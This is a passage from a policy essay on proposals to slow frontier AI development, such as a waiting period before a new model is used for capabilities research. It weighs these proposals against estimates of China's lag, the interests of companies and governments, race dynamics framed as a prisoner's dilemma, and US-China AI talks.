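Amodei (2026) then made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He also proposed a waiting period for new frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use such a model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could later lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build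 AI first", and wants to keep the chip controls.

The wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the shortest estimates of China's lag. But it wouldn't delay everything by that long, because companies could still sell the new model during the wait and their researchers could continue with older models. Each new model would bring another wait, though, so the delays could add up.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the overall effect. If the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are the middle of a wide range. The table subtracts these delays from three estimates of the lag, assuming that Chinese developers don't wait and lose no time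 themselves.

| Estimate of China's lag | Lag now, months | Lag after a 2-month delay | Lag after a delay of 3.5–5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 | 1 | China ahead by 0.5–2 |
| Epoch AI's index, average for January–August 2026 | 6 | 4 | 1–2.5 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 8 | 6 | 3–4.5 |

If CAISI's estimate of the lag is right, the United States could adopt the rule alone and stay ahead, but if Raschka's is right, it might lose the lead before AI could do most office work.

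The table probably exaggerates how much of its lead the leader would lose by slowing down, because followers learn from the leader and would slow down somewhat too. In the basic catch-up model, if the leader's growth rate falls by a tenth and the follower has strong ties to it, the leader loses 1.2 months of progress in the first year and more each year after that. But the lag falls only from 3.1 months to 2.4, and then stays there. The more Chinese developers depend on American advances, the less a slowdown would shrink the American lead.

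Anthropic has started with much less. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay his two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept it up, and the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff.

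#### The replies

Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that asked for them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His objection, which is unrelated to China, applies to a law that covers every model but is much weaker against one that covers only frontier developers.

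Trump's objection is about China. The day after Amodei's September essay, he said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In early November he was more flexible, saying that he didn't mind guardrails provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Taken literally, this condition is much easier to meet than staying ahead, because a rule that used up the whole American lead would only leave the two countries level. None of the estimates in the table implies that a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave the United States far behind.

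Lifland also sees the lead as short but reaches the opposite conclusion from Trump. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, more than the United States' lead over China allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

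By early December the calls had produced no new law. The laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to police themselves.

### Who gains from each estimate?

American laboratories benefit from different estimates of China's lag depending on the audience. A laboratory that sells shares benefits when investors believe its lead is large, because a cheap Chinese model of equal quality would threaten its prices. When it asks officials for chip controls or action against distillation, its case is stronger if they believe the lead is fragile.

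Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to list on the stock market when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit on every company's pace could help the leader by making it harder to overtake. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November essay. That is weak evidence of a selfish motive, because share prices move for many reasons and Anthropic is also accepting delays that its competitors haven't promised to match.

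Nvidia's interest is simpler, because export controls reduce its sales. Huang and Amodei disagreed about China and open models throughout 2026, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia can argue that the controls have failed if the gap is small, or that the United States can safely sell more chips if it is large. In July Nvidia joined Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others in an open letter defending open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether they were sincere. Nvidia has a commercial reason to be sincere, since companies that download models need chips to run them.

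Government agencies can also use a large gap as evidence that their policies are working, or a small one to support requests for more money and power. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. The case for that spending depends on what the models can do, regardless of the size of the lag.

Chinese companies that are raising money have a reason to appear close to the frontier, and DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks for V4 Pro made its lag look much shorter than CAISI found. But Tang Jie warned of a widening gap in the same week that Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, when a more optimistic claim would have suited its new shareholders. News organisations can have interests too. Chow's article in the South China Morning Post reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks, and credited two companies with the change. One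 of them, Alibaba, owns the newspaper, as the article discloses.

Most of these groups can use either a large gap or a small one, so it is hard to predict from their interests which estimate they will publish, but easier to predict which policy they will recommend afterwards. An estimate from an interested party can still be accurate, and readers can judge this by checking which models and tests were chosen for it.

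### Does talk of a race create one?

Critics argue that Washington's fear of losing has made the competition more dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to the belief that the first country with human-level general AI will win everything, which makes any Chinese gain an American loss. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead, on which abilities and for how long. He also asks how China would react if the United States came close to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

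The prisoner's dilemma, which Axios used to describe the laboratories, shows how beliefs could have this effect between countries. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

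Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and each gets a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

The result depends on the 4, the gain a country expects from racing alone. Suppose both governments came to believe that uncontrolled AI would endanger the winner too, and so valued racing alone at only 2.5. Each would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Politicians raise the expected gain when they say that the winner takes everything and lower it when they stress the shared danger. What people say about the race can therefore change how governments behave, even if the technology and the lag stay the same.

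The main reply is that the competition doesn't depend on American rhetoric. In 2017 China set the goal of leading the world in AI, and it had been pursuing self-reliance in chips for years before the export controls. The PLA is buying AI for war. If one side is going to race anyway, the other gets a payoff of only 1 by slowing down, and calmer language won't change that.

The history partly supports both views. China's plan was a reaction to a victory by a Western laboratory, and Schmidt used the plan to alarm an American audience. His commission then helped prepare the ground for the chip controls, and Chinese developers turned more to open models around the time of those controls. Each side had its own goals but also cited the other's actions as a reason to do more.

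Even companies that are wary of the word "race" find it hard to avoid. In *2028*, Anthropic warns that the word wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, but later in the paper it describes the contest for AI leadership as "in large part a race for compute".

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

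Trump and Xi took the next public step during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

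An incident channel would be useful if, for example, an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network and Beijing mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, so neither had to weaken its competitive position to agree to it.

The lag also affects the prospects for limits on development, which would be much harder to negotiate. Anthropic argues that talks on safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead, because it then has more influence. But a country far behind might refuse any limit that would keep it there. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity. This shows that an agreement doesn't require a large lead, though one case from a different technology doesn't prove Anthropic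 wrong.

An agreement to slow down AI research would be difficult to verify whatever the size of China's lag. A limit on research is harder to inspect than a limit on missiles, because a company could break it inside an ordinary data centre. Amodei regards evaluators inside companies as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, but an agreement with China would also require Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba to let them in.
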